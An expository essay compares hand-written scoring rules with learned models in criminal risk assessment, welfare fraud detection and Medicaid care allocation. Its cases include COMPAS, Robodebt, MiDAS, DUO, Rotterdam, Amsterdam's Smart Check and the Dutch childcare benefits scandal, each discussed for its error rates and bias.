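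These are estimates, because nobody knows what defendants would have done if a judge had treated them differently. Jung and colleagues used another model to predict those unknown outcomes, then tested how much the estimates would change if judges had noticed something relevant that was missing from the records. Even if that unrecorded fact doubled a defendant's odds of release and doubled or halved the odds of missing court, the estimates typically moved by only about half a percentage point.

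They then compared simple and complex models on 22 public datasets, for tasks such as judging credit applications and identifying malignant cells. Their measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Random forests using all available facts averaged 92%. Points sheets with at most five facts averaged 87%, about the same as full logistic regressions. That five-point gap could matter a great deal in cancer diagnosis, so complexity sometimes helps.

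Jung and colleagues also explain why the gap isn't larger. They treat simplification as adding random noise to the full model's scores. If those scores follow a bell curve within each class, then

AUC of the simple rule = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full model) / √(1 + γ))

where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into the share of cases below it, and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the scores within each class. With a full model at 90% and a γ of 0.25, the simple rule gets 87%. Even when γ is 1, it gets 82%. The noise changes many scores, but it often leaves the order of two people unchanged.

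Their points sheets are still learned, because the weights came from data and, in the 22 datasets, the choice of factors did too. The comparison is therefore between simple and complex models, and a law aimed at learned systems would cover both. It suggests that an agency could often use a simpler model with little loss of accuracy, which matters if complexity makes mistakes harder to find.

Research on reoffending mostly finds that simple models predict about as well as complex ones. *Which Method Predicts Recidivism Best?* (Tollenaar and van der Heijden, 2013) compared older statistical methods with machine learning on Dutch conviction records. Logistic regression and a similar classical method did at least as well as the newer techniques. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) gave online workers seven facts about each defendant from Broward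 County, Florida. Groups of workers predicted reoffending correctly about 67% of the time, and COMPAS about 65%. A regression using only age and number of previous convictions also reached 67%, about the same as the short CORELS list fitted to data from the same county.

That experiment seems to contradict Meehl, because untrained workers did as well as a formula, but they were told after every answer whether they were right, which judges rarely learn. Lin, Jung, Goel and Skeem (2020) repeated the experiment in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* and got nearly the same result under the same conditions. Without the feedback, people did worse, and formulas also did better than people on three other datasets. The finding about the two-factor regression doesn't depend on the workers.

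Some outcomes may be hard to predict however much data a model has. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds and their families, including school grades and eviction. They had nearly 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, collected from birth to age nine. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best models explained only about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5% for the other four outcomes. These models were only slightly better than regressions with four variables that an expert had picked.

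Learned models have since improved on data in tables. In *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model*, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on millions of artificial datasets. On real tables with up to 10,000 rows, it was more accurate than earlier methods, including the best models built from decision trees. They compared it with other learned models, so the results don't show how much it would improve on a points sheet. Better methods also can't supply facts that nobody recorded, and the lack of those facts may be what limits predictions about people's lives.

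### Scores after they go into use

A risk score that is accurate when it is created can become inaccurate within a few years. Illinois actuaries drew up a new parole table in 1938, using men released between 1925 and 1935. Michael Hakeem then checked it against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940. At every level of risk, fewer men broke parole than the table predicted, by an average of about 13%. A board that relied on the table would have kept some men in prison because it overestimated their current risk.

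A score's ranking of people by risk can also fail to hold in a new group. Barkev Sanders made a risk table from 5,683 federal prisoners released over a year and tested it on 2,838 released in the following six months. In the first group, failure rates rose steadily as scores got worse. In the second, they rose and fell with no clear pattern, and Schuessler thought any remaining relationship might be due to chance.

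Hand-written cutoffs go out of date too. If a new benefit halved rent arrears, a score of 3 on the housing sheets would mean about half the old risk, whether the committee or the statistician had chosen the points. But the statistician's table predicts a percentage for each score, so the association could notice the error by comparing predictions with results. The committee would first have to make such a table. Ohlin showed how to keep one current. He could update the Illinois table every year, without waiting for five-year results, because the number of men who broke parole in their first year had a stable relationship with the number who did so over five years.

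People may also ignore a score. The Public Safety Assessment turns nine facts, such as age and past convictions, into points but leaves the decision to the judge. One study estimated that using risk predictions could cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) reports that studies of real courts haven't found gains close to that size, partly because judges don't always follow the scores. In one experiment it cites, a court gave a judge the Public Safety Assessment in randomly chosen cases, and it had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

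### The COMPAS dispute

Two equally accurate rules can harm different people. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS risk scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have received a low-risk score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased. That same year, in State v. Loomis, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing.

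Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Another team of researchers found that this was true of the individual scores from 1 to 10 as well. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed both sides' findings and showed why they occur together. Her explanation uses four quantities, each measured within one group:

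- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people marked high-risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score marks low-risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the score marks high-risk.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly marks pN(1 − FNR) of them as high-risk. For every correct mark there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly marked high-risk, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives

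FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a risk score has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.35 in two groups, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.4. The false positive rate (FPR) is then 1 × 0.667 × 0.65, or about 43%, in the first group and 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.65, or about 29%, in the second. If the base rates differ and PPV is the same in both groups, FPR and FNR can't both be equal across the groups unless the score never wrongly marks anyone as high-risk. The base rates in Chouldechova's data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

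The consequences of unequal false positive rates depend on how a court uses the score. If everyone marked high-risk gets a year in jail and everyone else goes free, people who would not have reoffended spend an average of 1.7 months longer in jail if they belong to the group with the higher rate. If the court uses the same score to offer help with housing, people wrongly marked high-risk get help they may not need.

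Developers can choose which inequality to accept. If COMPAS had the same PPV for Black defendants as for white defendants, lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white level would have meant missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. A court could instead use a different cutoff for each group and let PPV differ. Chouldechova thinks this may be preferable in some cases, since even a small difference in PPV would allow much more equal error rates.

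The formula applies to a committee's points sheet, to Burgess's table and to a judge who sorts defendants into two groups. Accuracy affects the size of the gap. If the PPV in the example rose to 0.8 and nothing else changed, the false positive rates would fall to about 16% and 11%. Fitting a rule to data could therefore narrow the gap where it makes predictions much better. For reoffending, the studies comparing simple and complex models suggest there is little accuracy left to gain.

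### How bias gets into a score

People decide which factors go into most short scores, including whether to use race, even when they fit the weights to data. Stevenson and Cox find that Chicago's sociologists included race in their parole tools. The Harvard criminologists Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck left race and ethnicity out of theirs, although they relied on data more than Burgess did and weighted each of their six factors by how well it predicted failure.

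Data can add bias that no one chose. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) describes several ways this happens. Courts record arrests, so groups that police watch more closely appear to commit more crime. Records of missed court dates cover only the people judges released. Lenders know whether borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants they turned away would have repaid.

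If 30% of released defendants reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, but police catch half of the reoffenders in the first and a quarter in the second, the recorded rates will be 15% and 7.5%. A regression that included neighbourhood would add points for living in the first. A committee might never think of doing that, which is an advantage of hand-written rules. But if the committee gave points for past arrests, it would penalise the same people, largely because police catch more of the offenders in their neighbourhood.

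Testing a hand-written rule has the same problem, because the test would use the same records. Chouldechova warns that her results may have it too. US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some of the people counted as false positives may have reoffended without being caught. If police catch one group more often than another, the base rates are wrong too.

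A score may also work for the people its makers studied and fail for others. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. He argued that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous prisoners. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed that the service had broken its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The service had known about the concern since 2000 but kept using the tools without finding out whether it was justified. The Court did not find that the tools were biased, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims.

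The five tools had different origins. In the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, an assessor gives a prisoner 0, 1 or 2 points for each of 20 traits. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide takes its weights from follow-up data on about 600 offenders, and one of its items is the prisoner's checklist score. A law limited to learned systems might have covered the guide but not the checklist, although the prison service had the same duty to check both.

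### Images, text and unrecorded facts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from scores that combine a few recorded facts, but professionals often know more than those facts. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied 2,893 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Hospitals use a nine-item score to judge which of these patients can safely go home. The researchers sorted the patients into 669 groups whose members had identical values on all nine items. Even within these groups, the patients doctors chose to admit were more likely to get worse later. No rule that used only the nine items, whether hand-written or learned, could have made those distinctions.

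Learning makes much more difference when the input is an image or text. Jung and colleagues left image recognition out of their 22 datasets because they wanted tasks that a person could plausibly learn to do from the listed facts. A photograph may have a million pixels, and no single pixel is evidence of a tumour in the way that a missed court date is evidence that a defendant will miss another. In a 2012 photo-labelling competition, a neural network that learned its own visual features had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used features designed by engineers. Learned systems have improved greatly since then.

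Equal weights can't substitute for learning in such tasks, because nobody can list the factors or their directions in advance. The success of short scores is therefore weak evidence of how often a language model will make mistakes when it reads a medical history or answers a legal question. The base-rate formula still applies whenever someone uses such a model to sort people into two categories. If an employer uses one to choose which applicants to interview, and 70% of its picks from every group would do the job well, its error rates will differ between groups with different base rates.

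## Welfare and fraud systems: written rules and trained models compared

The harm from a score depends partly on how an agency uses it. Welfare offices have used both hand-written rules and learned models to look for overpayments and fraud, and courts, auditors and journalists have examined several of these systems' failures in detail. Comparing systems within welfare keeps the stakes roughly similar, since most of the people affected depend on the money.

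The comparison is still imperfect because hand-written rules in Australia and Michigan led directly to debts and penalties, whereas learned models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam only helped choose whose benefits officials would check. The closest comparison with the two cities is a Dutch student-finance agency that used a simple points formula for the same purpose.

### Robodebt

Between about July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated debt recovery scheme known as Robodebt. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the scheme took a person's income from tax records and averaged it over a period to get an assumed fortnightly income. It then compared this with what the person had reported at the time. If the two differed, the person had to explain why, and anyone who failed to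 do so owed a debt.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefit for the other half. The tax office records A$26,000 for the year. The scheme averages this over 26 fortnights, so it treats the person as earning A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefit, when they actually earned nothing. Under simplified rules that pay A$500 a fortnight and deduct 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, the person would appear entitled to only A$75. Although they owed nothing, the scheme would bill them A$425 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, or A$5,525 in total.

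Averaging causes no error if a person earns the same amount every fortnight. It can also miss real debts. Under the same simplified rules, someone who alternated between earning nothing and earning A$300 a fortnight, but reported no income, would owe A$75 for each fortnight they worked. The scheme would find no debt because their average income, A$150, is low enough for the full payment. An Austaxpolicy article, whose author wrote a report for the royal commission on Robodebt, explains that stable earnings are unlikely for people who don't work standard full-time hours. Students' earnings are especially likely to vary within a tax year because it doesn't coincide with the academic year.

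The rule itself was faulty, and officials were warned early. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. Policy staff added that a debt calculated by averaging might be wrong. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change. An appeals tribunal later rejected averaging as a basis for debts in numerous cases, but the government continued the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in its July 2023 report that averaging, as the scheme used it, did not produce accurate results.

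The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These totals don't give a false positive rate, because they don't show how many people owed nothing. The court's settlement has a category for people whose debts, properly recalculated, were at least as large as the amount the government had recovered.

A first settlement in 2021 provided A$112 million. Documents the royal commission made public then supported a further claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to SBS, an Australian broadcaster. People who had repaid money can take a fixed A$1,750 without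 proving any loss, or ask for an individual assessment that may pay more. The settlement also covers some bereaved relatives, because many documented deaths are connected with a Robodebt. The administrator expects to finish the individual payments in July 2028.

### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency also spread earnings evenly in some cases, on a consultant's advice, but it went further and used an automated system to accuse people of fraud. It began using this system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), in about 2013. The judge in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on logic trees, which are branching sets of if-then rules. The agency supplied the rules and a contractor coded them.

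When an employer's wage records didn't match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. The rules treated failure to reply within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, as fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of intentional fraud, even if the claimant indicated that the mistake was unintentional, and the program had no way to judge intent. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount. If the claimant didn't pay, it took their tax refunds and part of their wages.

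Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. Almost a year later, after her former employer disputed her eligibility, an examiner opened a fraud case and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She didn't answer it. In May 2015 the agency demanded that she repay an alleged overpayment of $7,095, plus a penalty of four times that amount, $28,380. She admitted in court that she had deleted some of the agency's e-mails unread because she was no longer claiming benefits, but ignoring an e-mail is very weak evidence of fraud.

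Michigan later reviewed 62,784 unappealed fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results separately for cases the computer decided alone and cases it passed to an investigator.

| Who handled the case | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
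| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The investigators may not account for the difference between 85% and 44%, because they may have received different kinds of cases. Staff also applied the same logic trees when they made fraud determinations, so they had limited room to correct the program. A reversal rate of 44% is still very high for a process that involves a person.

Accounts of MiDAS more often give an error rate of 93%. That number comes from an earlier state review of cases the computer had decided alone. Associated Press (2017) reported it, citing Sander Levin, the member of Congress who had requested the review. Both 85% and 93% are shares of fraud findings, not of all the claims the agency handled. Most people cleared in the larger review had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. MiDAS was mostly wrong about their intent, which was what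 triggered the penalties.

Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused and that those penalties led to foreclosures, repossessed cars and bankruptcies. One headline Carr cites blames "Faulty AI", which shows how easily a hand-written system's failure can be reported as an AI failure.

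The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015 and began refunding more than $20.8 million after the review. In January 2024, a court approved a settlement of a further $20 million for about 3,000 people. The settlement, reached in 2022, excluded some people whom the agency had wrongly accused (Michigan Public, 2022). In a separate federal case, an appeals court ruled in 2023 for the agency's supervisors because the procedures had not violated any clearly established law (Justia, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023). Michigan has also banned fraud findings that rest only on discrepancies a computer has identified, and that ban would apply equally to a learned model.

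### DUO's risk profile

The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, paid a higher grant to students who lived away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a risk profile to help decide which of these students to check with a home visit. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study that DUO commissioned from a Dutch non-profit, gives the formula:

risk score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

R₁ depends on the type of education. It is 1.2 for the lower levels of vocational training, 1.1 for the higher levels, 1 for universities of applied sciences and 0.8 for research universities. R₂ comes from a table based on the student's age and the distance to the parents' address. R₃ covers how long the student has lived away from home and certain mismatches between official records of the student's age. If R₂ and R₃ add up to 60, a student in lower vocational training scores 72 and a student at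 a research university scores 48.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, call this a simple rule-based algorithm, and Algorithm Audit found no self-learning or artificial intelligence in it. Staff chose the criteria from experience and common sense, partly by searching lists of students for patterns. DUO based the weights on a 2010 study of 934 students but kept no proper record of the method, so a regulator today might never find out whether a statistical procedure set them or staff looked at the results and picked round numbers. If a statistical procedure set them, the profile was a learned system in the same sense as the statistician's housing sheet, but if staff picked them, it was closer to the committee's.

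Algorithm Audit also warns that DUO may have selected those 934 students from cases that staff already found suspicious. If so, the weights would have been too high for the groups that staff suspected most. DUO would then have inspected those groups more and found more improper grants there. This kind of feedback loop can arise from relying on a simple table of past cases, although people usually associate it with machine learning.

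DUO regarded the profile as effective. Random checks found improper grants for 3.6% of students in 2014 and 3.8% in 2017, while the full process found them in 38.9% of cases in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019. The profile alone does not explain this difference, because staff also used other information to choose students from the scored lists. When Algorithm Audit tested the criteria on the random samples, some distances from the parents' home were related to improper grants, but age was not, and the results for education were inconsistent. The samples contained only about 14 and 11 improper grants, so the test could have missed a real relationship.

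The formula didn't use ethnicity or nationality, but in 2014 it marked students with a non-European migration background as high-risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin, mainly because more of them were in lower vocational training or lived close to their parents. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) showed this with data from Statistics Netherlands.

Staff then made the disparity worse. Among students the profile had already marked high-risk, they selected those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. Overall, students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely as those of Dutch origin to be on the list for a visit and 3 times as likely to receive a visit that found nothing wrong. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. The work instructions may explain some of the gap, since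 they excluded student houses and drew attention to students who lived with relatives. A PwC investigation, quoted in the minister's March 2024 letter to the lower house of parliament, found that applicants in neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant origin had probably faced more checks than the profile alone would have produced.

These data don't show whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often. The random samples were too small, and results from the visits mostly reflect whom DUO chose to visit.

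DUO's profile counts against the idea that readable rules are easier to correct. Its criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and in court judgments. Algorithm Audit found no evidence that parliament, the ministry, journalists or lawyers had used them to warn DUO about bias. After a scandal over childcare benefits, DUO checked whether the profile discriminated directly and correctly concluded that it didn't, but it seems not to have considered indirect discrimination. Journalists exposed the problem in 2023 by asking lawyers about their clients. Of 376 students the lawyers had represented, 367 had a migration background. Even with a readable formula, finding the disparity required data on students' origins, which DUO didn't hold.

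More than 350,000 students received a score, but far fewer suffered direct consequences. *Studiefinanciering* (2026), a letter to parliament from the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science, counts about 12,000 students who had a home visit but no penalty, and about 10,000 who also had to repay money or pay a fine. The government apologised in 2024 and decided to reverse all financial penalties based on these checks. In the April 2026 letter, the minister also accepted that the state was liable for damage. Students who were penalised will receive an offer of €2,000 plus interest, and those who only had a home visit will be offered €500. The offers include students who had broken the rules, because DUO had obtained its evidence against them unlawfully. The ministry expects to spend €80 million on this, about half of it on administration, and to finish in 2030.

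### Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam used a learned model to help choose which welfare recipients to investigate. The model was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones. It learned from about 12,700 past investigations and used 315 facts about each person, so a committee could not have debated it line by line the way DUO's staff could have debated three criteria.

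Lighthouse Reports and WIRED found that the model scored roughly 30,000 people and that officials considered the scores when deciding whom to investigate. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) says the city used the algorithm to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people, which appears to confuse the number scored with the number denied benefits. A high score could still have serious consequences. Lighthouse Reports describes home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes, and says that small errors led to large repayment demands or the loss of all benefits.

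Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and its training data, rebuilt the system and tested it. They concluded that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender and was also inaccurate. Language skill was one source of ethnic bias because it can act as a proxy for ethnicity, much as distance from the parents' home did at DUO. Gender was a direct input. A committee drafting a points sheet might well have hesitated to assign points for being female.

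Rotterdam could have run such tests itself. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* quotes Rotterdam as saying it never ran code to check whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. DUO hadn't checked this either, though its formula had three criteria. Complexity made Rotterdam's model harder to understand, but it doesn't explain why neither organisation measured who was on its lists.

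Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021, after external auditors found that people couldn't tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results. The journalists tested it two years later. DUO used its profile for eleven years. With only one system of each kind, the difference may be due more to Rotterdam's auditors than to learned models.

For two decades, more than a hundred Dutch municipalities also used a cruder tool, a fraud scorecard that consisted of a spreadsheet and a script. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes its results as random and prejudiced. In some places, people with high scores faced much stricter checks, including unannounced home visits, than people with low scores.

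### Amsterdam's attempt to remove bias

Amsterdam knew about these failures when it developed Smart Check, a model meant to identify welfare applications that needed further investigation. The city published information about the project, tested the model for bias before using it, and consulted a council of welfare recipients, which opposed the project. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of learned model that shows how much each factor contributes to a score. It used 15 factors, such as a person's assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age.

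Leaving them out didn't prevent bias. According to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, the city's tests found that the first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men somewhat more often than women.

The city responded by reweighting the training data, which means counting some past cases more heavily than others. Take 1,000 invented cases. Investigators recorded problems for 200 of 400 people with a non-Western nationality (50%) and 180 of the other 600 (30%), so the rate for everyone is 38%. A standard form of reweighting gives each case the weight

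w = share expected if group and outcome were unrelated / share actually observed

The weight for people with a non-Western nationality and a recorded problem is 0.38/0.50, or 0.76. For other people with a recorded problem, it is 0.38/0.30, or about 1.27. Among people without a recorded problem, the weight is 1.24 for those with a non-Western nationality and 0.89 for the others. Both groups now have a weighted problem rate of 38%, so a model trained on these cases is less likely to use factors associated with nationality as signs of a problem.

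In tests, reweighting largely removed the differences by nationality and gender. Amsterdam then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch nationals and women now more likely to be wrongly flagged. The model also flagged more people for investigation than the city had hoped and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed it. The city ended the project that November.

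Reweighting balances past cases but can't guarantee balance among new applicants. A pilot of this size also wrongly flags few people in each group, so chance may explain part of the reversal. Either way, the Amsterdam result is a reason to trust successful bias tests on past data less.

Still, this is the least harmful of the failures described here. Amsterdam had said in advance what the model had to achieve, measured whether it did, and stopped when it didn't. Hand-written rules can be tested the same way. Australia could have tried income averaging on a few hundred people whose payslips it already had, and would probably have discovered the problem within weeks. Amsterdam was more careful partly because the earlier scandals had made people nervous about algorithms, which is some evidence that treating learned systems with special suspicion can do good.

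### The childcare benefits scandal

The best-known Dutch case combined a learned model with a hand-written rule. From 2013, the tax authority used a risk classification model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff would check. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

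Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If a check found that they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the entire benefit for the year. For example, a family might have costs of €12,000, receive a benefit of €10,000 and be able to prove only €1,500 of its €2,000 contribution. Under this all-or-nothing rule, it would owe €10,000. If the benefit were reduced in proportion to the costs the family could prove, it would owe €417.

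The model mainly affected which families got into trouble, while the repayment rule mainly affected how much they owed. A rough calculation can separate the two effects. Suppose the authority checks 2% of Dutch families and, because of the model, 4% of families without Dutch nationality, and that half of the families it checks have the €500 gap. Among 10,000 families without Dutch nationality, 200 would then owe a total of €2 million. Removing the bias would halve this to €1 million. Keeping the biased model but using the proportional rule would cut it to about €83,000.

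Singling people out by nationality is wrong even if the resulting bill is small, and a fairer repayment rule would not have prevented it. But the repayment rule also ruined families whose cases did not involve the model. In 2014 the authority stopped the benefits of more than 200 families because they used the same childminding agency, which investigators suspected of fraud. Officials also treated missing paperwork as dishonesty, as in Michigan. They labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence and then refused them an affordable repayment plan.

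The parents' lawyers, the National Ombudsman, journalists and two members of parliament gradually exposed what had happened. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, had upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years before abandoning it in October 2019. A parliamentary committee concluded in its December 2020 report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that the government, parliament and the courts had all failed these parents, and the cabinet resigned a month later. The Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its use of nationality data. Parents whom the government recognises as victims receive at least €30,000. By 2025 it had recognised about 40,000 and was still processing claims.

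If the EU's AI Act had been in force, it would have covered the risk model but not the repayment rule, which falls outside the Act's definition of AI. An assessment of the model might have caught the use of nationality. A good assessor would also have asked what happened to people after a check, and so might have noticed the repayment rule.

### Why these failures give no failure rates

Hand-written rules look worse on these cases alone, because Robodebt affected more people than the penalties from all the other systems combined. But this difference in scale largely reflects who was using the systems, since Australia and the Netherlands ran national programmes, while Rotterdam and Amsterdam are cities.

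More importantly, these cases are not a random sample. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries before focusing its investigation on Rotterdam. It chose Rotterdam because, of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code, not because the system was especially novel. Feathers adds that officials sent some of the key information by accident. Systems in more secretive places may be better or much worse. Failures also tend to become public when they hurt enough people for lawyers to bring a class action, or when a journalist thinks an algorithm will interest readers.

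Such filters mean that the same number of reported scandals can fit opposite conclusions about which kind of system fails more often. Suppose a country has 1,000 hand-written systems and 100 learned ones, and newspapers report five failures of each kind. If 50 hand-written systems failed and a tenth of those failures became public, while 10 learned systems failed and half became public, then learned systems failed twice as often, at 10% against 5%. If instead 100 hand-written systems failed and one failure in twenty became public, while five learned systems failed and all five became public, then hand-written systems failed twice as often.

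According to Holstege and colleagues, the chair of the Dutch Data Protection Authority has warned that discriminatory rule-based algorithms are "around every corner" in the executive branches of government. This is an informed opinion rather than a count. Comparing written rules with trained models would require a list of the systems in use, a random sample of each kind and the same audit for all of them. DUO's random checks on students show the value of random sampling, since they found improper grants about a tenth as often as the targeted visits did.

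The cases show that a short, readable rule can harm hundreds of thousands of people and stay in use for years, and that a carefully tested model can still fail on new applicants. The table applies the EU definition as if each system were in use in the EU today.

| System | Origin of the rule | Main error | People affected | Measured error or disparity | Who exposed it | Outcome | Would the EU definition reach it? |
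|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Officials | Averaged uneven income | About 433,000 faced unlawful debts | A$1.763 billion unlawfully claimed; no error rate | Tribunal, courts, royal commission | Settlements of A$112 million and up to A$548.5 million | No |
| MiDAS | Agency's logic trees | Treated silence or certain answers as fraud | About 40,000 wrongly accused | 85% of computer-only fraud findings reversed | Claimants' lawyers, state review | Refunds and a $20 million settlement | Probably not |
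| DUO | Staff chose criteria; weights came from a data study | Criteria stood in for migrant origin; staff selection added to the disparity | About 22,000 visited, 10,000 of them penalised | Unjustified visits 3 times as likely for students with a non-European background | Journalists, then auditors | Penalties reversed; offers of €500 or €2,000 | Unclear |
| Rotterdam | Learned from past investigations | Used gender and stand-ins for ethnicity | About 30,000 scored | Discrimination by ethnicity and gender | Auditors, then journalists | Stopped in 2021 | Yes |
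| Amsterdam Smart Check | Learned from past investigations | Bias correction failed on new applicants | Nearly 1,600 applications in the pilot | Bias reversed direction in the pilot | The city's own tests | Abandoned in 2023 | Yes |
| Childcare risk model | Learned from past applications | Used nationality to select people for checks | Unknown share of the scandal's victims | Regulator found discrimination | Data Protection Authority | €2.75 million fine, partly for the model | Yes |
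| Childcare repayment rule | Officials and courts | Reclaimed a full year's benefit over small gaps | Large share of about 40,000 recognised parents | No error rate | Ombudsman, lawyers, journalists, parliament | Rule abandoned in 2019; at least €30,000 per recognised parent | No |

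## Health care: written formulas and trained models compared

Health care has well-documented failures of both written formulas and trained models. Unlike in the welfare cases, hospitals usually find out which patients got worse, so researchers can measure how often a system was wrong. At least one team has also scored the same patients with both kinds of system.

### Arkansas's home-care hours

Arkansas's Medicaid programme pays for carers who help elderly and disabled people with tasks such as bathing and dressing, so that they can live at home. Until 2016 a nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of care they needed. The state then began using a formula to set the hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had been getting 56 hours a week. Lecher (2018), in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, reports that the formula cut this to 32,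 although her condition hadn't improved.

A nurse still asks each person more than 280 questions, but only about 60 of the answers affect the hours. Branching rules use those answers to sort people into 23 groups, and everyone in a group gets the same number of hours. Some people lost dozens of hours a month because they scored 3 instead of 4 on a single item. *ARChoices*, a factsheet by the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyers who challenged the formula, reports that the state set the hours for each group and admitted in court papers that it had lost the data behind them. A state review in May 2016 found that 47% of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. Officials said many others had gained hours but produced no figures on the size of the changes.

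Some of the cuts were mistakes. The software vendor had installed a version of the formula that ignored diabetes. Brant Fries, president of interRAI, the non-profit that designed the formula, later estimated that this hurt about 19% of recipients. He considered the choice between versions marginal, and New York uses the one without diabetes. The vendor had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people wrong results, mostly too few hours. A mistake was discovered in federal court only because a lawyer asked Fries to work out one plaintiff's category himself.

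Seven recipients sued in state court in 2017, alleging that the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. The state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them. In May 2018 the trial court barred the formula for everyone until the state adopted it properly. The court made no finding that the formula was inaccurate; it ruled against the state because the public notice hadn't described the change adequately, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*.

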